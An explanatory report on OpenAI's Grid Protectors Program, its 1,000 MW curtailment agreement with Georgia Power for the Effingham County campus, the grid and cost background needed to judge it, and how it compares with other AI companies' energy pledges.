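# OpenAI's Grid Protectors Program and its pledge to cut data center power use at grid peaks

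## What does a reader need to know about power grids and AI data centers?

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced the Grid Protectors Program, a pledge that the US data center campuses it develops itself will draw less electricity when extreme weather or another emergency strains the grid. The program starts in Effingham County, Georgia. Geman reported in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (2026) that the company has promised to cut demand at a planned campus there by up to a gigawatt (GW), roughly the power use of 700,000 homes.

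To judge this pledge, readers need to know why a grid runs short of power, since it has plenty to spare for most of the year.

### Power, energy and the peak

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity. Engineers measure it in megawatts (MW), with 1,000 MW to the gigawatt. Energy is the total electricity used over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), and household bills are based mostly on it. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day. If it drops to 60 MW for three hours on a hot afternoon, it saves 120 MWh, only 5% of the day's energy. But during those hours the utility has 40 MW more for other customers, which helps in a grid emergency because the shortage is usually of power.

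Batteries can now store some electricity for a few hours, but not nearly enough to run a region, so power plants must match their output to customers' use from second to second. American grids run on alternating current that oscillates 60 times a second, and the Department of Energy notes that each change in demand disturbs this frequency. It falls when customers use more than the plants produce and rises when they use less. Automatic controls then raise or lower the plants' output to restore it. Regional bodies called balancing authorities oversee this balancing. If supply and demand fall out of balance, local or even wide-area blackouts can result, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency.

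A utility therefore needs enough capacity for the worst hour it can reasonably expect, perhaps a freezing January morning when electric heaters run all over the state. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study of how much new demand the grid could absorb, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) observe that some of these extreme peaks come less than once a year on average. They compare typical use with the peak using the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the power sector will generate almost 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, or about 500 GW on average, while the Duke figures imply a combined peak of some 760 GW. The national load factor is thus roughly two-thirds, and much of the equipment stands idle much of the time.

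Georgia has the same problem on a smaller scale. Georgia Power's winter peak was 16,236 MW in 2024/25 and was forecast to grow by 9,354 MW, according to figures before the Georgia Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator. A 1 GW cut would equal about 6% of the 2024/25 peak.

A region needs more generating capacity than its expected peak demand, because a power plant may fail in the hour when customers need it most. Planners call the expected extra capacity, as a percentage of expected peak demand, the reserve margin. With a peak of 10,000 MW and a margin of 15%, a region needs 11,500 MW. Most regions aimed for about 15%, according to the EIA's *NERC’s Summer Reliability Assessment highlights seasonal electric reliability issues* (2018), which draws on data from NERC, the nonprofit that oversees grid reliability in North America. Texas fell short that summer. Its 78,146 MW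 gave it a margin of 10.9%, about 2,000 MW below its 13.75% target. Georgia Power's targets are higher. In settling the company's 2025 resource plan, the Georgia Public Service Commission approved long-term targets of 26% in winter and 20% in summer. At the winter target, each 1,000 MW of peak demand requires 1,260 MW of capacity.

The formula matters for OpenAI's pledge because planners subtract any demand that they expect customers to give up on request before adding the margin. If 1,000 MW of the 10,000 MW peak in the example belongs to such customers, planners count only 9,000 MW, and at a 15% margin they need 10,350 MW of capacity instead of 11,500 MW. The lower figure is enough only if those customers cut back when asked.

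### Customers who agree to use less

This kind of arrangement is called demand response. A customer uses less power when the utility or grid operator asks, normally in return for a payment or a lower rate. For example, the EIA describes contracts that let operators temporarily turn off some air conditioners or industrial processes. In 2018, demand response amounted to 6% of demand in PJM, the grid operator for a large area running from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, and less than 2% in New England. The cut in power use is called a curtailment, and demand that a customer can lower, delay or move is called flexible load. A data center can draw less power from the grid by running its own generators, sending work to another site or doing less computing.

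Most customers, including households, buy firm service, which means the utility promises them power at all hours and has to plan to meet their demand at the peak. A customer with non-firm service accepts that the utility may cut its supply under agreed conditions. Utilities have sold this "interruptible" power to factories for decades, usually at a discount. Data center developers tend to care more about getting connected sooner than about the discount.

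Interconnection (the studies, approvals and construction needed to link a large customer to the grid) has become slow. Norris and colleagues cite delays of up to seven to ten years at some utilities. Equipment shortages are part of the reason. By June 2024 the wait for a transformer had reached two to five years, up from less than one year in 2020, and costs had risen by 80%. The studies also contribute to the delay. Engineers model the grid at its most stressed with the new customer connected, then work out which lines, transformers and breakers they would have to add. The list is longer if they must assume that the customer will draw its maximum power throughout the peak. A customer that can reliably cut its use in those hours may be able to connect while the utility postpones or avoids some of the upgrades. In some arrangements, the curtailments end once the utility has finished the upgrades,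 and the customer then has firm service.

### What an AI data center does with its electricity

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. AI servers carry specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, uses equipment sales to estimate where the electricity goes. It multiplies the number of machines in service by the average power each draws and by the hours in a year, then adds the overhead of the buildings.

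That overhead, mainly cooling and losses in power distribution, used 31% of the electricity consumed by all US data centers in 2024. Networking equipment, which moves data between machines, used 4.5%, and servers and storage used the rest. Engineers compare sites by power usage effectiveness, the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Smith and colleagues put the 2024 average at 1.45 for all data centers but 1.145 for those serving AI equipment. At 1.145, only about an eighth of the electricity goes to cooling and other overhead, so an AI campus cannot shed much load by turning down the air conditioning. To cut its grid use deeply, it has to reduce computing or switch to another source of power.

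AI data centers do two kinds of computing, training and inference. Training means building a model by feeding it large amounts of data, and it can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question typed into ChatGPT. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers work at 80% of their computing capability on average over a year, and inference servers at only 20% by 2030. The inference figure is low because people send questions when it suits them and the operator has to own enough machines for the busiest moment, much as a utility needs enough power plants to meet peak demand.

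An idle server still uses electricity. Based on measurements, Smith and colleagues assume it draws 20% of its rated maximum, although some industry experts told them it could draw up to 50% where operators keep machines ready for instant replies. Assuming for simplicity that a working server draws its full rating, a training server averages 84% of its maximum over the year and an inference server 36%. The inference figure is less certain because, although several experts agreed that utilization is low, Smith and colleagues found no data to verify it. They also expect training's share of AI servers' power to fall from about 35% in 2024 to roughly 20% in 2030 as inference's share grows.

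Although the load varies, at least at sites that serve users, planners have treated data centers as constant loads. The EIA models national server demand as essentially flat across the hours of the day, according to its *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026). Utilities go further when they study new connections, assuming that every large customer will draw full power at the same time, including at peak hours, according to *Power Access for AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Its author, Arushi Sharma Frank, wants that practice changed and has an interest in the change, since she advises Emerald AI, a company that works on making data centers flexible. But she concedes that planners have had some reason for caution, because data center operators have lacked the data to prove how their sites will run.

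Data center companies long insisted on "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. An operator that holds to that standard is unlikely to volunteer to cut its power use at grid peaks. OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, told Geman that he no longer hears other large companies defend the standard.

A data center can draw power steadily and still use less than the grid capacity it has reserved. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only around half of theirs, because operators want spare equipment and room for maintenance. They add that good records on this are lacking.

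### How Georgia Power recovers its costs

Georgia Power has 2.8 million customers and is a regulated monopoly. A household in its territory cannot switch to a rival, and in exchange the state, through the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC), controls what the company may charge. The PSC has five elected commissioners and a professional staff.

To set rates, a commission first works out how much the utility needs to collect in a year. That total includes operating costs such as wages, maintenance and taxes, a yearly share of the cost of building plants and lines, and a return on the money investors still have in them. The commission then divides the total among households, businesses and industry, and sets prices meant to bring in each group's share. Customers usually pay for fuel through a separate charge. Because the return grows with the amount invested, a utility can earn more by building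 more, so regulators have good reason to examine its plans closely before construction starts.

In Georgia the review begins with an integrated resource plan, in which Georgia Power forecasts demand and proposes how to meet it. The Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC)'s *Order Adopting Stipulation* settled the 2025 plan by adopting an agreement between parties to the case. The agreement let Georgia Power seek approval for up to 8,500 MW of new capacity from a bidding round for 2029–2031, with the final amount depending on a later demand forecast. Approving particular plants and contracts, known as certification, is a further step, and so is setting rates. The PSC's *Order Granting Joint Petition of Georgia Power Company* (2025) extended an existing rate plan at the request of the company and the PSC's Public Interest Advocacy Staff, the employees who argue for the public interest in its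 cases.

A very large new customer affects everyone else's rates mostly through fixed costs, which stay the same whether the equipment is busy or idle. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $100 million a year and sales of 1 million MWh has to recover $100 per MWh. If a new customer buys another 250,000 MWh a year and the utility can serve it with existing equipment, that amount falls to $80. If the customer adds to the peak and the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on plants and lines, the amount rises to $120, unless the new customer pays the difference.

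According to Geman, OpenAI argues in the blog post announcing the program that AI's steady demand helps spread the cost of the grid over more sales, and that the promised flexibility can hold demand down at busy times. Norris and colleagues accept this reasoning only if the added load does not raise the system's overall peak.

### How much electricity US data centers use

Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million MWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. In the central forecast, data centers account for about a third of all growth in electricity use from 2024 to 2030. When they varied their assumptions one scenario at a time, those about inference servers mattered most. More intensive use and higher idle power together added over 20% to the 2030 figure.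 *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that works with the power industry, uses data on operating, unfinished and announced sites and projects a similar range for 2030, 9% to 17% of US electricity.

Forecasts in gigawatts are harder to compare because they may count different things. Spread evenly over the year, 649 TWh is an average draw of about 74 GW. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use half of the grid capacity they reserve, so they double that figure to estimate that the sites would need 148 GW of grid connections. The research firm BloombergNEF, which bases its model on chips, expects demand of about 118 GW in 2030, as Walton (2026) reported in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* cites BloombergNEF for a projection of more than 100 GW by that year. None of these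 figures is an estimate of how much new power plant capacity the country must build. Some campuses will generate their own electricity, and Smith and colleagues caution that the generation a grid must add for a new customer may differ from the size of the connection the customer requests.

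## What did OpenAI promise in November 2026?

OpenAI's announcement of 2 November contains one binding commitment to cut power, which covers only Project Camellia, the campus planned for Effingham County, Georgia. Under an agreement for that site, Georgia Power can call for a cut of up to 1,000 MW. For its other future US campuses, OpenAI promised to work out arrangements with utilities and publish the details later.

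The table sorts the main statements by how firmly they bind OpenAI. The statements come from OpenAI's post, Geman's report and Newsroom America's summary of the post, *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026).

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Georgia Power can call for a cut of up to 1,000 MW at the Effingham County campus | Signed obligation |
| OpenAI will pay the full infrastructure and electric-service costs of that campus | Commitment, apparently part of the same agreement |
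| OpenAI will develop arrangements for future campuses to use less power when the grid is under strain | Aim, with terms still to be negotiated |
| Flexibility will be a core part of how OpenAI builds and runs its campuses | Aim |
| Georgia Power's customers will save about $950 million a year from 2029 | Claim about benefits, based on the utility's forecast |
| AI's steady demand spreads the cost of the grid over more sales | Claim about benefits |

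### Which campuses the program covers

The program covers US campuses that OpenAI develops directly, according to Geman, and OpenAI writes of "our future campuses". It therefore appears to exclude sites already under construction and capacity that OpenAI rents from others.

That leaves out a lot of computing. Before the end of 2025, OpenAI said in *Seizing the AI opportunity* that Stargate, its program for building data centers with partners, would add nearly 7 GW of computing capacity over three years at sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin. *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) reported that the Georgia campus is slated to need roughly as much power as three reactors at Georgia's Plant Vogtle produce. That is a little over 3 GW, or about half the size of the planned Stargate additions.

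OpenAI has made a looser promise about the Stargate sites. In *Stargate Community*, it said it would work with utilities and grid operators on strategies for running AI campuses as flexible loads, which could use less power when a peak or other stress on the grid was forecast. Its example from Wisconsin is mostly about supply and cost. Its partners Oracle and Vantage are working with the utility WEC Energy Group on new generation and capacity, including solar power and battery storage, and the developers are covering all the investment in power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. These measures may well help other customers, but they don't oblige anyone to cut the site's demand at a peak.

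A practical reason to limit the program to OpenAI's own campuses is that a utility normally contracts with the company that takes the electricity, which at a rented site may be the landlord or a cloud provider. As a tenant, OpenAI could run less computing during an emergency, but it could not give the utility the right to cut power to another company's building. It could ask its partners to negotiate such a right, or make it a condition of new leases. Otherwise, even a new data center would stay outside the program if OpenAI rented it.

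On 5 November OpenAI published a broader set of commitments, *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. They apply to future US campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*. These are probably, in most cases, the sites it develops directly. If OpenAI built a campus, sold it to an investor and leased it back, however, the site would fit the 2 November description but might not fit the 5 November one.

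### The commitment in Georgia

The Georgia agreement is older than the program. In August 2026, staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission approved Georgia Power's contract to supply the campus, adding new protections for ratepayers and some transparency provisions, Kann and Swartz reported. Geman describes the program as a plan to take existing commitments national, so the new element in November was the plan to include other campuses. The gigawatt in the headlines was already part of OpenAI's commitments in Georgia.

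The contract carries more legal weight than the rest of the announcement because another party can enforce it, whereas a blog post gives a utility no comparable right. If OpenAI opened a campus in another state without agreeing to cut power use at grid peaks, it would risk embarrassment and perhaps trouble with local officials, but the utility could not use the Grid Protectors Program to demand a reduction.

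OpenAI has described the Georgia arrangement in two ways. On 2 November, according to Newsroom America's summary, it called the arrangement "flexible demand response", which suggests that the campus lowers its own use when the utility asks. Three days later, according to EconoTimes, it said the agreement allows Georgia Power to cut deliveries by up to 1,000 MW during high demand. The later description is stronger because a utility that controls deliveries depends less on the customer's cooperation. Both versions give only a maximum cut, and even that would leave the campus drawing about two-thirds of its planned power.

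### What OpenAI aims to do elsewhere

OpenAI says "we'll develop arrangements for our future campuses to reduce electricity demand", which, read strictly, is a promise to negotiate. It says its goal is to make flexibility something utilities can call on, and in another passage, which Geman quotes, it describes making flexibility a core part of its campuses as "our ambition". Geman's report that OpenAI is "vowing to reduce" electricity use at the campuses it develops is stronger than the company's own wording.

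The negotiations are to settle how much a campus can cut its demand, how quickly and for how long, any of which could decide whether an arrangement is useful. A campus that needs a day's notice can help with a forecast cold snap, but not with a power plant that fails without warning. One that can hold its cut for three hours may get a region through a summer evening but be of little help in a two-day winter storm. The cut also has to be large and certain enough for a utility to plan around.

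The parties also need to agree on a starting point for measuring the cut. Suppose a campus has a contract for 1,000 MW and promises to give up 300 MW, but is drawing only 600 MW when the utility asks for the cut. If the contract measures the cut from the contracted maximum, the campus may draw up to 700 MW and doesn't have to do anything. If the contract measures from actual use, the campus has to come down to 300 MW. The weaker version is still of some use to planners, because they know the campus will never draw more than 700 MW in an emergency, but it gives the grid no relief in that hour. The difference matters in practice because Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve.

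OpenAI has a fair argument for leaving the terms to each site. Some grids are most strained in winter and others in summer, and their rules for large customers differ. OpenAI also cannot guarantee a particular contract, because the utility has to agree to it. But it could have set a minimum, such as a share of each campus's load that it would always offer to cut, and left utilities free to take less.

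### The benefits OpenAI claims

The announcement's best-known comparison equates the 1,000 MW cut with the demand of 700,000 homes. Newsroom America says this means their average demand, and adds OpenAI's remark that this is more households than Washington, D.C., and Boston have together. Dividing 1,000 MW by 700,000 gives about 1.4 kilowatts per home, or a little over 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which is reasonable for a household. But Georgia Power would ask for the cut when demand is high. On a freezing morning, a home with electric heating uses far more than its average, so 1,000 MW would supply considerably fewer than 700,000 homes.

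Georgia Power expects the $950 million a year in savings to come from its whole portfolio of large-load agreements and from expected growth, with Project Camellia as one part. OpenAI puts the benefit at $15 a month or more for a typical household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The forecast doesn't show how much of this money, if any, comes from the campus's ability to cut its demand.

OpenAI may also gain faster grid connections, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* lists among the program's benefits. EconoTimes reported that one of the policy proposals OpenAI published on 5 November calls for easier grid connections for campuses that can safely use less power when it is scarce. The prospect of connecting sooner gives OpenAI a commercial reason to follow through on the program.

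OpenAI cautions that flexibility cannot replace investment in new energy supply and transmission, according to Newsroom America's summary. For example, a campus that draws a steady 1,000 MW uses 8.76 million MWh a year. Cutting its draw by 300 MW for 50 hours would save 15,000 MWh, or less than 0.2% of that. Power plants would still have to supply the rest, and even during the cut the grid would have to deliver 700 MW to the site.

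### Protection if a project fails

OpenAI said in the announcement that long-term contracts and financial assurances can protect a utility's other customers from paying for equipment that nobody needs. They could face that bill if the utility builds plants and lines, which may take years, for a campus that its owner then delays, shrinks or cancels. A long-term contract commits the owner to pay for many years. A financial assurance, such as a deposit or a bank guarantee, gives the utility money if the owner fails to pay.

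On 2 November, OpenAI spoke only generally about what financial assurances can do. By 5 November, it had pledged to provide them at its own future campuses before major spending begins, according to EconoTimes. The company also asked state utility commissions to require similar protection from other large customers. A commission's rule would legally bind OpenAI as well as competitors that have promised nothing.

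These assurances cover the risk that a campus never opens or uses much less power than expected. They may not help if the campus opens on schedule and pays its bills but fails to reduce its demand on the coldest morning of the year. A contract needs a separate remedy for that, such as a fine or a switch the utility controls.

### What the program lacks so far

Neither Geman nor Newsroom America mentions a national target in megawatts. The 1,000 MW figure applies to Georgia, and OpenAI has not extended it to a list of planned sites or said what share of its future load should be flexible. Neither account mentions a deadline for signing the next agreement or for having one in place when a campus opens. OpenAI could therefore run a new campus for some time while still negotiating with the utility, and still say that it was carrying out the program.

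They also describe no penalty outside Georgia for falling short. The policy proposals of 5 November do include measurable commitments and ways for governments to recover benefits from developers that break their commitments, but EconoTimes links these to public tax incentives. OpenAI argued in the same document that companies' voluntary commitments need support from federal, state and local rules. That argument is persuasive, and it also applies to the Grid Protectors Program.

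In its announcement of 2 November, OpenAI promised details of each arrangement once it was final. It later committed to annual progress reports as well, and to publishing each site's electricity and water consumption. Yearly totals would be of little use for checking whether a campus had cut its demand at a peak, though. In the example above, the cuts lower annual consumption by less than 0.2%, which a slow month or a delayed shipment of servers could easily hide. An outsider would need hourly figures for the site, as well as when the utility asked for a cut and how much it requested.

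At the launch, OpenAI named a power-cutting agreement for only one campus, in Effingham County, and with only one utility, Georgia Power. EconoTimes' report on the commitments of 5 November adds no others. It says OpenAI and a partner, SB Energy, have together committed $6 million to childcare in Pike County, Ohio, but describes no agreement there to reduce demand when the grid is short of power.

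## Why did OpenAI make the pledge, and what have other companies promised?

John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that the program came from a shift in the industry's thinking, better technology and feedback from communities. Two commercial reasons probably mattered as much, though McCarrick does not mention them in Geman's account. Data centers that can cut their load may get a grid connection years earlier, and OpenAI has begun developing campuses itself, so it now has to deal directly with utilities and neighbors.

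### Public anger over bills and data centers

By the fall of 2026, much of the community feedback was hostile. On 3 November, the day after OpenAI's announcement, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. In all but one, they backed restrictions or rejected proposals that favored development, according to a Ballotpedia count in Sataua (2026), *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*. Democrats won the House and the Senate that day on a campaign that supported curbs on data center construction, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.

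Electricity bills are a large part of the complaint, and politicians of both parties have heard it. *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* (Datoc and Green, 2026) described voters who were angry with both parties because they feared a local data center would raise their bills. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republican members of the Public Service Commission with Democrats after a campaign largely about the cost of electricity. Capitol Beat reported that the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, says Georgia Power has raised rates by nearly $40 since 2023, presumably on a typical monthly bill. Even if OpenAI never cited the election, it had good reason to offer households something, because it needed the commission's staff to approve a 3.2 GW contract the following year.

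People object to data centers for more than their effect on bills. Over half of Americans consider them bad for the environment, according to Pew Research figures that Statsenko cites in *OpenAI переименует дата-центры в вычислительные кампусы*, an article on a Russian business site. A promise to use less power for a few hours a year does little to address that concern or neighbors' worries about noise and water.

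The pledge may do more for people who worry about bills and blackouts. Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, found it hard to determine how much households pay for data centers and how much they benefit, so residents can't easily check whether a company has covered its own costs. A promise to use less power at peaks is easier to understand. In July 2026, OpenAI told residents in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* that the campus would cut its consumption before periods of high demand affected households. Ratepayer advocates in Georgia liked the idea because Georgia Power might then need fewer power plants and lines, according to Capitol Beat, but they said they had too little information to judge its effect.

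The timing suggests that OpenAI expected the election to go badly. On 1 November, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on the policy push OpenAI was planning for after the vote and predicted that Washington would become harsher on AI companies. *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (Moon, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the wider commitments it published on 5 November were in the works before the vote. The earlier report makes that believable, but OpenAI could still have been preparing for a defeat it expected. The election explains less about the gigawatt in Georgia, which OpenAI had agreed to by July, but it may explain why OpenAI turned a local arrangement into a national program and announced it on the eve of the vote.

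OpenAI particularly wants to avoid moratoria, or temporary bans on new data centers. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote a memo comparing support for a moratorium to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. Lehane presumably meant that candidates who backed a moratorium would regret it in the 2028 election. After the midterm results came in, he was more conciliatory and wrote that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action", Sataua reported. But OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company would press ahead with building, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

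The phrase "compute campus" is part of the same effort to win people over. A spokesperson said it better describes the scale and role of what OpenAI is building, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's plan to make data centers less hated* (2026). OpenAI also argues that these sites create lasting work for skilled tradespeople and local suppliers, because the hardware needs regular upgrades. Allen Adamson, a brand strategist whom Sataua interviewed, was unconvinced by the new name: "You can’t rename your way out of a problem." Adamson thinks a new name works best after the product has improved, and the Grid Protectors Program would be that kind of improvement if its cuts in power use are real.

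### The wait for a grid connection

A faster connection could be worth far more to OpenAI than the computing it would give up. If Georgia Power called for the full 1,000 MW cut for 50 hours in a year, the campus would lose 50,000 MWh, or about 0.2% of what it could use running at 3,200 MW all year. If the campus opened a year late, it would lose the whole year's computing.

*Flexible Data Centers* (2025) estimates that a 500 MW data center could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than through the usual process, if it accepted a flexible grid connection and also brought its own capacity, for example by paying for generation or batteries. The estimate is based on a utility's real transmission data and models of the wider power system and individual sites. Because it assumes both measures, a developer who only agreed to occasional cuts might save less time.

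A Duke University policy brief for state regulators, *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, makes the same case more generally. Large customers that commit to cut their use when directed can connect faster and at lower cost if they have the batteries, generators or operating methods to do it. According to an article in Utility Dive, data centers should connect faster and on better terms if they deliver verified flexibility and can ride through grid disturbances.

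Google has been open about this motive. Michael Terrell, its head of advanced energy, wrote in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (2026) that Google's newer contracts use demand response to connect data centers faster. The cuts help the utility meet demand while it builds the generation and storage it will need.

The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's Georgia campus. Georgia Power is due to deliver the 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032. In its July announcement, Georgia Power (2026) presented the 1,000 MW cut as a way to keep its system reliable, while OpenAI presented it as a way to protect households. An earlier start may well have been part of the deal, but the evidence for that comes from what other companies have done.

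### OpenAI becomes a developer

OpenAI has relied on other companies to build most of its data centers. Stargate Community, its January 2026 plan for the sites it shares with partners, describes Oracle working with developers in Wisconsin and Michigan. Microsoft also builds AI campuses for OpenAI, and for those OpenAI pointed to Microsoft's promises to local communities. At a site in Pike County, Ohio, SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines, according to OpenAI.

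In Effingham County, by contrast, OpenAI is designing and developing the campus itself, the American Public Power Association reported. That lets the company sign the kind of contract the program needs. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to leave the neighbors to a partner, since residents can direct some of their anger at a partner that owns the site. Geman observed that OpenAI was moving into construction just as the backlash over electricity threatened the industry's plans to expand.

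This doesn't explain why OpenAI pledged to cut power use when most of its competitors had promised only to pay their costs. One possible reason is that a developer that has already signed one large flexible contract can offer similar terms to the next utility and county officials.

### The retreat from "five nines"

A few years ago, the industry's standards might have ruled out such an offer. McCarrick told Geman that at a meeting about a year earlier, another hyperscaler (a company that runs very large cloud data centers) was still defending "five nines", or 99.999% availability. "I don't think anybody's doing that now," he said.

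The standard leaves little room for demand response, because a single three-hour shutdown would use up about 34 years of allowed downtime. A campus that cuts only part of its power use can keep its most urgent work running, but its operator must still let some machines slow down or stop when a utility asks.

McCarrick's story is one person's recollection of a meeting with an unnamed company, and he has an interest in presenting OpenAI's program as the way the industry is going. Google's record partly supports him. In 2025 it agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to shift some of its computing when their grids were under strain, according to The Hill's *Google strikes agreements with 2 grid operators to restructure data center demand*. So at least one of the largest companies had accepted interruptions to some of its work by about the time of McCarrick's meeting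 or earlier.

But Google's Terrell wrote that there are limits to how flexible a given data center can be, and that this capability will be available only at certain locations. McCarrick's "anybody" is probably too broad, because companies may have stopped demanding near-perfect availability for every machine while still wanting it for some.

### What OpenAI had promised before November

OpenAI published Stargate Community on 20 January 2026, in response to what Ramesh (2026) described as mounting pressure from communities, regulators and policymakers over power bills. Its central promise was that OpenAI would pay its own way on energy so that its operations did not raise local electricity prices. Further down, the document listed approaches that a site's plan might use, including running campuses as flexible loads and paying for new generation and grid upgrades.

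OpenAI's examples were about power supply. In Michigan, the project was to use existing power plants and finance a new battery installation. In Texas, SB Energy planned to build enough generation and storage to cover most of the power needs of a campus in Milam County. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of OpenAI's plan and a similar one from Microsoft were still unclear.

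On 4 March, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. President Trump had announced the pledge in his State of the Union address the week before. The companies agreed to "build, bring or buy" new generation for their data centers and to pay for the power lines and other equipment needed to serve them, according to TechInformed. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes the agreement as non-regulatory, which means no agency enforces it.

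In the White House pledge, the companies' only commitment on grid emergencies was to coordinate with grid operators to make their backup generators available. This could have much the same effect as a cut in power use, but it gives utilities no fixed number of megawatts to plan around. The emphasis was on supply. For example, Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said xAI would develop 1.2 GW of generation as the main power source for its supercomputer, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

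The Georgia agreement, for 1,000 MW over 25 years, followed in July, but it did not immediately change what OpenAI offered elsewhere. On 7 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, who had set out standards for data centers in the state. OpenAI committed that the projects it develops would not shift costs onto households or small businesses. On emergencies, it said only that it would work with utilities and the state's grid operator to run its projects responsibly "during periods of system stress". It gave no figure for Texas and did not mention the Georgia agreement.

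The Grid Protectors Program made flexible operation a standing aim for every campus OpenAI develops. In January it had been one option among several. OpenAI described this to Geman as a move from aspirations to a practical framework. That description is partly justified, because utilities now have a signed agreement to use as a model. But the new promise is narrower than the earlier one, Stargate Community, which also covered partners' sites.

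Three days later, OpenAI announced plans to publish a "local compact" for each data center, with commitments tailored to the site, and to provide annual updates once construction is underway, Deutscher reported. If the compacts include the size and conditions of any cut in power use, residents will be able to compare campuses.

### What other companies have promised

Most large AI companies have promised to cover their electricity costs, but far fewer have specified how much load they will cut. Google is the clearest example, apart from OpenAI, of a company that has.

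| Company | Promise on costs | Promise to reduce load | Megawatts | Signed contract for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate Community, White House pledge and November commitments | Yes, at campuses it develops | Up to 1,000 at one campus | Yes, with Georgia Power |
| Google | White House pledge; separate promise for a Wyoming site | Yes, at some data centers | 1,000 in total | Yes, with five utilities |
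| Microsoft | January plan and White House pledge | Backup generation in emergencies | None in the pledge | None in the pledge |
| Amazon | White House pledge | Backup generation in emergencies | None in the pledge | None in the pledge |
| Meta | White House pledge | Backup generation in emergencies | None in the pledge | None in the pledge |
| Anthropic | Pledge of February 2026 | Not covered in Deutscher's account | None reported there | None reported there |

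Google reached its total of 1 GW in March 2026, when it added agreements with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy to its two from 2025. Under these contracts, it limits or delays some of its machine learning work when a utility needs relief. Google's total matches OpenAI's but is divided among five utilities, an average of 200 MW each, so the loss to any one grid would be fairly small if one data center failed to respond. Georgia Power is to get its whole 1,000 MW from one customer at one site, which gives it a much larger resource but would make a failure much more serious.

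Google also had its contracts in place some months before OpenAI announced anything in Effingham County. OpenAI's plan is broader in that it aims to make every campus it develops flexible, while Google expects to do this only where conditions are suitable. But Google has signed contracts in several states, and OpenAI has so far signed one.

Google promised on 5 November to pay for all the electricity used by a planned $17 billion data center in Wyoming and to finance the related grid upgrades. Deutscher reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had made a similar commitment in February. Microsoft announced its plan in January, shortly before Stargate Community. Ramesh reported that Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the cost of its power and to invest in replenishing the water its data centers use.

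Amazon and Meta signed the White House pledge and praised it. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called its commitments an important baseline for protecting ratepayers. Meta has also taken a small step on flexibility by signing an open letter in support of Flex MOSAIC, EPRI's system for classifying large customers by how flexible their power use is. More than 50 organizations have signed the letter, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. A shared classification would help utilities compare offers from different companies, but the letter does not commit Meta to cut any of its power use.

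When a company pays for new plants and lines, it keeps those costs off household bills, but the utility still has to get the equipment built before the next peak. If the company can also cut its load, the utility may not need to build some of that equipment. OpenAI and Google have offered to do both, which makes their commitments more useful to a grid that is short of capacity now.

### Do voluntary promises head off binding law?

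Bob Sherrier, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, is wary of promises that no one can enforce. Georgia's Public Service Commission already has a rule requiring data centers to cover their own costs. In 2026 state legislators considered a bill that would have made the requirement a law, which the commission could not change on its own. Sherrier told Capitol Beat that the industry opposed the bill, and he summed up its position as "We promise but don’t make it enforceable." The bill failed. Sherrier was speaking about the industry and did not accuse OpenAI in particular of lobbying against the bill.

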